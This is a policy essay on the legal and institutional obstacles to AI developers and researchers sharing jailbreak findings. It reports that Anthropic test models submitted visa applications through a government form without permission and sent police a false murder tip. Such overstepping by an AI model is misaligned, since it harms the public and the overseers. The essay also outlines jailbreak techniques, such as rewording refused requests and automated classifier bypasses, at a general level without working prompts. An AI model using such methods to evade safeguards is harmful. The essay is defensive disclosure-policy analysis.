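Even with a full antitrust exemption, A's lawyers would have other reasons to hesitate about sending its chemical-weapon prompt to developer B or a government institute. The prompt could become evidence in a lawsuit, or a journalist could ask the institute for a copy. Parts of the material might be illegal to send, and the agency that received it might use it against A.

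### How a finding becomes evidence

Someone who sues a company for negligence must show that the company could have foreseen the harm. This is difficult when a criminal caused the harm, because a deliberate crime often breaks the legal link between the company and the injury unless the company had reason to expect the crime. A red-team report can supply that reason. Suppose B's chatbot helps a man make a poison in May, and B's files contain A's warning from March and B's own test, in which the prompt worked in 35 of 100 attempts. The victim's lawyers can demand those files before trial, and B will struggle to argue that nobody could have predicted the attack.

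Written evidence that a company knew of a danger can also increase the damages it owes. Punitive damages punish conscious disregard of a danger, which is hard to prove without showing what the company knew. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The jury had heard about Ford's own crash tests. Courts are still working out how product-liability law applies to chatbots, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

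A warning can also help the company that receives it. If the company blocks the reported prompt within ten days, its records show that it acted carefully. Ignorance isn't a reliable defence, since a court can ask what a reasonable developer would have found by looking. The legal risk is greatest for a company that receives warnings faster than it can act on them. That could easily happen with jailbreaks, because a filter often misses reworded versions of a blocked prompt, and the company's records still show that it knew about the original.

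Companies sometimes have lawyers direct an investigation to keep its results out of court, but this doesn't always work. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an outside firm's report on the breach. The court thought the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway for business reasons, and noted that the firm's report had gone to regulators and about 50 employees. A jailbreak report written for engineers and sent to a rival would be even harder to protect. The 2015 Act on cyber threats preserves legal privilege for the information it covers and creates no duty to act on a warning, but it probably doesn't cover the chemical-weapon prompt.

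### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2026 Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on when agencies might have to publish sensitive information that companies had given them voluntarily.

The main protection is the Act's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer therefore has good reason to get that promise in writing. Agencies must also generally warn a company before releasing its confidential material, so it can object or go to court.

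The closest precedent comes from nuclear power. INPO, the body through which American nuclear operators inspect each other, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports on safety problems on condition that the Commission keep them private. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission could refuse, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and wouldn't customarily release them to the public. A jailbreak that a developer voluntarily reports to CAISI seems to fall under the same rule.

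The exemption for information obtained from others fits less well when CAISI's own testers discover a jailbreak, because the agency didn't obtain it from anyone. CAISI could still withhold the jailbreak if it were classified. If the work took place under a formal cooperative research agreement, federal law would also let the agency protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years. One of UK AISI's exemptions has the same gap, but UK AISI has more alternative grounds for withholding information.

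| Material | US exemption | UK exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A company's trade secrets or commercial information | Exemption 4 | Section 43 |
| Information a company supplied in confidence | Exemption 4 | Section 41 |
| Material that would endanger national security | Exemption 1, if classified | Section 24 |
| Details that would help criminals | Exemption 7, if compiled for law enforcement | Section 31 |
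| Confidential information from another government | Exemption 1, if classified | Section 27 |

Under sections 24, 27, 31 and 43 of the British law, officials must release the information if the public interest in doing so outweighs the harm. Section 41 has no such test, though a court deciding whether a release would breach confidence also considers the public interest. A developer can't be certain how officials will weigh the two. They could easily justify withholding a working chemical-weapon prompt, but the decision would be much closer for a summary showing that the developer had ignored the flaw for six months. Nobody appears to have obtained a jailbreak under either country's law.

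### Material that companies may not be able to send

Export controls can restrict a private message between two safety teams. Under the main US rules for civilian technology, giving controlled information to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person works in the United States, unless they are a permanent resident. Published information is generally exempt. A developer could therefore need a licence to email a British engineer something that it could lawfully put on its website. This gives developers an incentive to publish dangerous findings that they want to keep confidential.

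Most prompts are probably not export-controlled. The greater risk is in the outputs A attaches as proof, such as working attack code or steps for making a nerve agent. Security researchers ran into this problem in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries, added rules on "intrusion software". In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, company founder Katie Moussouris writes that the wording accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She was among the US experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work. Those exemptions should help with a cyber jailbreak, but they weren't written for findings about chemical weapons.

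The June 2026 controls restricted access to Anthropic's models, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They would have barred a foreign engineer on the safeguards team from running a reported prompt to check whether the fix worked. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal checks on users' nationality. Meserole also wanted guidance on what companies may share with each other under export-control law.

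Laws on child sexual abuse images are stricter. Possessing such images is a crime in the US and Britain, and US law has no general exception for safety testing, only a narrow defence for someone with fewer than three images who promptly destroys or reports them. A tester who finds that an image generator will produce this material can't send the output to another developer. The recipient can't safely try the prompt either, since a successful test would create an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-safety groups test whether models can produce these images. Britain also makes it an offence to possess text containing information useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Safety testing is probably a reasonable excuse, but an engineer might want a lawyer to confirm that before accepting A's chemical-weapon transcript.

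### When sharing sets off a reporting duty

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents to an authority. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its code of practice explains how.

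| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from tampered or stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | A model's part in a death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach, among others |
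| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from the state's public records law | State records law protects trade secrets and some safety information | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

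A jailbreak that only testers have used does not trigger any of these reporting requirements. Harm to a few people can also fall below the American thresholds. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a criminal used B's chatbot to poison three people, B might not have to report it in California, but under the EU code it would have to report a death within ten days.

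California also protects reports after developers submit them. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. Developers can also confidentially submit summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. An annual report, first due on 1 January 2027, will give the public anonymised, combined information about incidents, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

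Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the AI Office a report on each new model, with test results, including those from red-teaming, and sample inputs and outputs. The regulator can therefore see a weakness before anyone has come to harm. Meta declined to sign the code, but the AI Act's reporting duty applies whether or not a developer signs.

The Frontier Model Forum warned at its NIST workshop in May 2026 against sharing schemes that "inadvertently trigger reporting obligations". New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, can start when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose developer A sends its rival, developer B, a message on Monday morning that includes signs that criminals have used B's model in a mass poisoning. B may then have until Thursday morning to report, even if its engineers haven't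 finished checking A's evidence. B's lawyers might therefore prefer not to receive more such messages. The Forum also warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

Opponents argue that developers can use a confidential exchange to keep bad news from regulators. The INPO case gives this argument some weight, because a group sued for information about safety problems at nuclear plants and lost. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, also reported that the FTC's investigation came amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

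Legislators could address both concerns by protecting the message but not the facts in it. A regulator would then be unable to punish B for receiving A's warning, but B would still have to report any poisonings. A law could also give the recipient a few days to verify a rival's claim before the reporting period began.

### A federal demand for disclosure

On 9 October 2026 the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that the announcement came a day after Anthropic told the State Department that its models had used government systems without permission. Anthropic had discovered this in late September. The State Department said that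 a test model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public web form, and that officials had processed none of them. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

The task force didn't name a penalty or a means of enforcement. Its statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, so the demand may rest on that agreement rather than on a statute. The demand also covers more than the state laws do. The visa applications probably wouldn't have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the model wasn't evading its developer's controls. But "incidents" is vague enough that a cautious company might wonder whether a successful jailbreak counts.

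### The government as tester, customer and enforcer

The task force that receives these reports is led by officials whose agencies also investigate AI companies or buy from them, so a company that reports a flaw can be informing both its investigator and a major customer. Andrew Ferguson, one of the co-chairs, also heads the FTC, which was already investigating Anthropic when the company made its disclosure. Another co-chair, Emil Michael, is an undersecretary at the Pentagon, which awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

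The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on 14 October. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers. If an advertisement calls a model safe and a red-team report from the same month describes a universal jailbreak, the FTC could use the two together as evidence of deception. Also on 14 October, state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

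A confidentiality agreement between two developers doesn't override an FTC demand for documents. If developer A sent developer B its jailbreak last year, B may have to include it in what it gives the FTC. The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations. Curi's source didn't name any, but an organisation that tests for several developers, or runs an exchange among them, could hold findings from all of them. Federal law exempts documents obtained this way from freedom-of-information requests, although the FTC can still use them in court.

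The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. Companies have to warn investors about such risks, so the statement is weak evidence that officials have singled Anthropic out.

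The June export controls raised a similar problem within the Commerce Department, which contains both the bureau that administers export controls and CAISI, which tests models with developers' consent. In the weeks before Fable 5's release, Anthropic had worked with the US government and UK AISI on testing the model's safeguards. Three days after the release, Anthropic received an order that gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said the government at first gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Officials who could restrict the model had received the finding before Anthropic had what a developer would normally need to fix the problem.

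Amazon's role is less clear than it first seemed. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering an administration request for feedback. If that is right, Amazon didn't go to the government on its own initiative to report a company it had invested in. But developers deciding whether to answer similar requests now know the consequences that answering can have.

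People also disagreed about how serious the finding was. Moussouris, to whom Anthropic had privately shown Amazon's paper, wrote that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one demonstration attack in the paper. Moussouris and Anthropic both opposed the controls, though Anthropic's comparison with other models is specific enough for the government to check.

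Combining the government's roles has some advantages. CAISI tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards before the government lifted the controls, and an enforcement agency without technical staff might have taken longer to lift them. But testing had become almost a condition of sale. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Miami Herald, although CAISI's agreements describe any changes to a product as voluntary.

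American aviation has kept safety reporting largely separate from enforcement since the 1970s. Pilots and controllers send confidential reports of near-misses to NASA, which removes their names and passes the lessons to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could stop CAISI from giving volunteered findings to the FTC or the export-control bureau, with an exception for serious harm. The rule would be hard to maintain for a jailbreak that threatened national security, because officials would feel obliged to act on the finding.

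### What has happened to sharing so far

The clearest documented change is Anthropic's promise to share more. On the day the export controls ended, the company committed to notifying the government of significant jailbreaks, sharing the safeguards it builds in response, giving officials its threat reports before publication, and taking part in the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the June executive order. Anthropic had strong reasons to offer this after losing 18 days of sales, so the promise is evidence that pressure can produce commitments, but not that anyone has become more willing to volunteer bad news.

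Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it has slightly inconvenienced users by flagging more harmless coding and debugging requests. This partly supports a warning from security experts in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that developers might remove abilities that defenders rely on. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the controls. Moussouris went further and predicted that no new frontier models could be developed or released if this was the administration's best approach. That prediction was wrong, at least after the government lifted the controls, because Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in September.

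For closed channels, the most relevant prediction is that developers will tell institutes less because they fear what other officials will do with the information. Thurnherr made a version of this argument about institutes that share too widely, but had no data to test it. The prediction is plausible, and the events of June and October give companies more reason for caution than they had in 2025. But no public record shows a developer withholding a finding because of a lawsuit, a freedom-of-information request, an export rule or the FTC, though such a decision would leave little trace outside the company.

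CAISI could look for a change by comparing how many findings developers volunteered in the months before and after June. It would need to count separately the reports that companies now feel obliged to make. Suppose a developer used to volunteer ten findings a month, and now volunteers four and files eight that the task force requires. Its total has risen from ten to twelve, but its voluntary reports have fallen by more than half.

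## Whether closed sharing shuts out academic researchers

Officials at CAISI can see the findings that developers send them, but university researchers who study jailbreaks mostly can't. These researchers can share their own findings privately, by reporting a flaw or joining a company's tests, but they see very little of what others have found.

### Who can get in

| Channel | Who can enter | What a university researcher gets |
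|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's exchange | Six member companies, with a trial planned for other frontier developers | What the Forum publishes |
| CAISI's and UK AISI's testing | Developers with agreements, and government testers | Mostly what the institutes and developers publish |
| A company's red-teaming campaign | Testers the company picks | Access to a model, and the tester's own results |
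| A bug bounty | Anyone, or invited researchers only | A payment, often on condition of silence |
| Coordinated disclosure through CERT | Anyone who has found a flaw | The advisory, once developers have had time for repairs |

Under the Frontier Model Forum's planned trial, universities would not be among the first to receive findings, and neither would small developers, such as a start-up that adapts another company's model for hospitals. The Forum has said it may build further channels for industry, governments and "relevant stakeholders", which could include universities, but it has not committed to doing so.

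Companies recruit academics as testers. Ahmad and colleagues list academic groups among the outsiders who might red-team a model, and think these outsiders can broaden the testing beyond what a company's staff had planned. But the company chooses the testers and which version of the model they use. A chemist who joins a campaign learns how the model responded to their own prompts. Joining does not give them access to the jailbreaks that a rival company sent through the Forum.

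Developers of open-weight models get a lot of free outside testing because researchers can download the models and attack them without risking an account ban. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) thought that most outside testing at the time focused on OpenAI's models and, because they could be downloaded, Meta's Llama models. However, an open-weight developer outside the Forum isn't told about attacks that members have found on their closed models. It needs those warnings before release because it can't change copies that others have already downloaded.

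### What researchers miss

Researchers outside the channels go without attack data for building defences, knowledge of which defences failed, and the means to check what developers say.

Teams building jailbreak detectors usually start from public collections of prompts, which can be narrow. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained its detector on one public dataset, then tested it on 200 other prompts, half of them jailbreaks, from the collection that had supplied the first dataset's jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks were plain instructions, such as telling the model to play a character with no rules. Neither set included attacks that a program had refined by trial and error, so a good score on this test would be weak evidence that the detector could stop such attacks.

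Public collections also have poor records of when people used each attack, whereas a developer can read the date from its own logs. To test whether detectors keep working as attacks change, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) had to put jailbreaks in chronological order. It matched prompts across two public collections by comparing the first 150 characters, and discarded 18 whose dates didn't fit.

Academics would find it harder to replace shared findings about which defences failed. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a hosted chatbot refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the model declined, a filter caught the request or the website cut off the answer. Suppose a disguised request fails 95 times in 100. The model may have refused all 95 times, or it may have refused 40 times and answered 60, with a filter blocking 55 of the answers. The company depends heavily on one filter in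 the second case, but an outsider sees 95 refusals in both. UK AISI's testers could tell these cases apart in 2025 because Anthropic gave them live classifier scores and unprotected versions of the model. Studying open-weight models doesn't provide this knowledge, because a downloaded model usually lacks the filters and account bans that protect a hosted one.

Outsiders also struggle to check claims about testing. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then had an AI attacker make 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models while changing only its instructions. The wording significantly affected how often the attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm. A company that reports a 3% success rate therefore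 tells readers very little unless it also explains what it asked its testers to do. Some red-teamers reasonably keep their instructions secret to prevent misuse, but readers then cannot interpret the result.

### Evidence from researchers who met obstacles

Much of the evidence about obstacles comes from a series of papers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT. For the 2024 paper, 23 authors compared the policies of seven AI companies and drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They found that the companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in the companies' models. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Some people who applied to company access programmes never heard back, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI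 helped.

Some researchers responded by showing their findings only to a few close contacts. These closed channels had no rules and reached even fewer developers than the Forum does.

Longpre and colleagues admit that their sample is skewed. It includes people who chose to do safety research and leaves out those who gave up or never had access, so it may understate how many were deterred. It could also exaggerate how often companies punish researchers, because people who have had an account suspended are more likely to join a paper on the subject. The paper shows that the problems existed in 2024, but not how common they were.

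*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes reports that AI developers targeted researchers over their work and that researchers were told to redact parts of their findings. It compares this treatment to the early hostility between software companies and the people who found their bugs, which eventually led to today's disclosure procedures.

Nobody appears to have systematically surveyed researchers about being refused data or access. The companies could supply most of the information for such a survey, because they know who applied to their programmes. If 1,000 people applied in a year and 300 got access, 200 were refused and 500 heard nothing, the main problem would be understaffed programmes. If 600 were refused, and most of those had criticised the company, favouritism would be more likely.

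Nearly all of these accounts also concern access to models. None describes a researcher who asked the Forum for its jailbreak repositories and was turned down. Researchers might not be asking, since the Forum advertises no way to apply.

### What a research safe harbor would change

A research safe harbor is a company's promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith. The 2024 proposal has two parts because a company can punish researchers by taking them to court or by closing their accounts.

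The legal part is a developer's promise not to sue the researcher. In the US, the developer could otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking technical locks. To be protected, the researcher has to follow the company's disclosure rules, report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If the two sides disagree about good faith, the company can't be the only judge, whereas Meta's and Anthropic's 2024 policies reserved that judgement for the company. The promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges, so it wouldn't help a tester whose prompt produced an illegal image.

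The technical part is a promise not to close researchers' accounts. To keep it, companies have to distinguish researchers from criminals, who send many of the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or giving suspended users a proper appeal.

OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety after reading an early draft, although the wording remained ambiguous. Policies can still be narrow in practice. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described confidentiality terms that didn't clearly let a researcher warn a second developer.

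A safe harbor would help academics produce more findings of their own, but it would not give them access to the Forum's exchange. The model commitments in the 2024 paper cover dealings between one researcher and one company, so someone who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' chatbots would still have to contact each company separately.

### One report for every affected developer

A follow-up paper from 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, addressed that problem. Longpre and a group of specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbors, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected. The paper did not test these measures.

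In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to build the infrastructure. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, then showed prototypes to 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT and the Frontier Model Forum. Some of the security researchers among them tried the reporting form on real flaws they had found earlier.

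Among the 12 systems, one form had 7 fields and another had 53. Three systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, including the forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the team found "little evidence" that developers passed reports to competitors. This is compatible with the Forum's statement that its members share jailbreaks, because a member could send an outsider's report through the Forum's exchange without telling the outsider or anyone else. Still, a researcher who reports to one developer has no good reason to assume that the others will hear about it.

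In the earlier example, a researcher might find that the disguised chemical-weapon request works on the chatbots of both developer A and developer B. With FLARE-AI, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool gives directions to the proper authorities and stops the report.
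2. The form then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory, and there are up to 30 in all.
3. The researcher names the affected models, and the tool suggests their developers, coordinators such as CERT and public incident databases as recipients.
4. The researcher chooses among them. The tool sends each one a version its software can read, by email or a direct connection.

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target than an exchange that holds everyone's unfixed flaws. It is designed to send full technical details to developers but only public information to incident databases. Academics could learn from the databases that a flaw existed, and roughly what kind, without getting a prompt that exploits it.

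The tool relies on the researcher to know which models are affected. Finding out may require testing five companies' products, possibly in violation of all five companies' terms, so the tool routes reports much better when researchers also have a safe harbor. The researcher could instead send the report to every developer on the list, but that would make a leak more likely. The tool's designers acknowledge that small developers may also find it harder to connect their systems to it. They have collected comments from users, but no figures yet on whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

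### Whether academics need the private data

Developers can argue that outsiders lose little from closed sharing. Academics can invent their own attacks without access to an exchange, and have done so successfully. By early 2024, outside researchers had got past safeguards using requests in rarely used languages, strings of characters found by a program and ordinary persuasion techniques. Others had used companies' own customisation services to train the safeguards out of a model.

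People also post plenty of jailbreaks publicly on social media, sometimes before telling the developer. Researchers have access to some real conversations too, and *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) looked for jailbreaks in more than 2 million of them. Adding universities to an exchange would increase the risk of a leak, and university computers are probably easier to break into than a frontier developer's.

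The best reply is that attacks made in a laboratory may differ from those that developers face. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Anthropic researchers assembled 28 jailbreaks from bug bounties, the US and UK institutes and academic papers. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked working safeguards, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on academic attacks. An outside team would have struggled to assemble the same set.

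The study tested whether a jailbreak makes a model worse at the task it then performs, as earlier work had suggested. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score on science tests, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest setting. Both models faced the same jailbreaks, so the strength of the model explains at least much of the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that unrealistic attacks had misled academics.

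Zhu and colleagues didn't set out to compare academic attacks with the others, and no published study appears to have measured how much the difference matters for defences. A Forum member could do this fairly easily by training one filter on public jailbreaks and another on both public and private ones, then testing both on 100 recent attacks from its own logs. If the first filter caught 60 and the second caught 85, academics would be missing something important, whereas if the first caught 84, public data would be nearly good enough. The company could publish those numbers without releasing any prompts.

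The value of outsiders' own contributions is also unmeasured. The earlier leak calculation depended on whether an outsider adds at least about half as much as an insider. Academic attacks in a company's test set show that outsiders contribute something, and studies cited in the FLARE-AI paper found that outside disclosure led companies to patch ordinary software much faster. Neither shows how much outsiders add in finding jailbreaks. The cases for admitting every university to the exchange and for admitting none are therefore both weak, the second particularly so when a few research groups could get access under strict conditions.

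### Arrangements between secrecy and publication

One option is to give selected academics supervised access. Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities and non-profits approve researchers and issue them traceable keys to a company's models. An institution would be responsible for misuse by the researchers it approved. They cite the University of Michigan, which handled outside access to Meta's social media data. Their proposal spreads the work of vetting and gives the company less control over who gets access, though a company could still pick only a few friendly partners. It was designed for access to models, but a university could vet people for access to jailbreak data in much the same way.

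A secure room offers tighter control. Government statistical agencies use such rooms to let approved researchers analyse confidential records under supervision, and staff check the results before anyone takes them away. A researcher could similarly bring in a jailbreak detector, run it on the Forum's repositories and leave with a table of results. But a secure room protects jailbreaks less well than tax records, because a person can easily remember a one-sentence jailbreak but not a million records. It would be safer for the Forum's staff to run the detector and send back the score. The researcher would then learn how many attacks the detector missed but not why, which researchers often need to know to improve it.

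Delayed publication needs less staff. A student studying how attacks change over time can use a year-old collection. The risk of publishing also falls as developers improve their filters. When Zhu and colleagues tried their 28 jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests, many almost never got past Anthropic's newest classifier. Publishing those would give an attacker little help against Anthropic's protected models, although some might still work on an open-weight model with no filter. Other jailbreaks shouldn't be released on a timetable. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the same classifier 92% to 100% of the time, with almost no loss in answer quality. Davies and colleagues had already described the method publicly, which shows that a strong attack doesn't always stay confidential.

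The Frontier Model Forum plans to share tools that would benefit the wider safety field but are too sensitive to release publicly. This could be the most useful arrangement for academics because the Forum already holds the material. It hasn't said who would qualify, what the tools would contain or whether users could publish their results. A test set for dual-use prompts would be valuable to a university group, but if the group had to ask the Forum's members before publishing a bad score, it would be no better placed than a tester under a company's confidentiality agreement.

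Some useful material can be shared openly. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked an open collection of security tools, guidance and teaching materials first for cost-effectiveness, ahead of systems for sharing threats and incidents. General lessons from closed channels could be added to such a collection. It couldn't include jailbreaks that still work, so it would do more to help new developers avoid known mistakes than to help researchers study new attacks.

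### A parallel from cryptography

The December 2026 debate over weaknesses in encryption is only a parallel, because the flaws AI models found were in other systems, not in the models themselves. It still shows one developer choosing among different degrees of secrecy within five months.

| Announced in 2026 | What the models found | Who got the details |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher | Everyone |
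| 30 November | A quantum attack on some lattice-based encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers | A panel of outside cryptographers, then everyone |
| 5 December | Weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | The US government, and a restricted group at Anthropic and OpenAI |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the July attacks affected no system in use. The November result was also far from practical. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports the panel's calculation that the attack would take more than 2^1000 operations, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. False rumours that AI had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption, had circulated for two weeks before Anthropic published. The panel's assessment gave readers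 a more reliable source than the rumours or the company's word.

The December weaknesses were more sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found them separately while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates (Anthropic, 2026). *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, distinguishes these findings from the November result, which had been easy to confuse with them.

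Keeping the details secret hurts defenders less with an encryption flaw than with a jailbreak. A bank can switch to the new post-quantum standards without knowing how the old encryption fails, but developer B needs A's prompts to test its chatbot. Cryptographers outside the restricted group can't check the companies' statement that the new standards are unaffected, though they can draw some conclusions from the companies' own schedules. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, while US and British authorities have set a target of the start of 2031.

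Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) the day before the joint statement. She supports holding back a dangerous discovery while people assess it and prepare a fix, but opposes slowing the research because no one can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she also has a commercial interest in the subject.

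Goldwasser, whom the companies quoted in support of continuing their research, agrees that it should continue. But Goldwasser also credits decades of open scrutiny and independent review for the strength of modern cryptography, and wants AI companies to coordinate with academic cryptographers as well as security agencies. The joint statement mentions close consultation with the government but does not mention outside cryptographers. A panel like November's could examine the restricted findings under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its conclusions.
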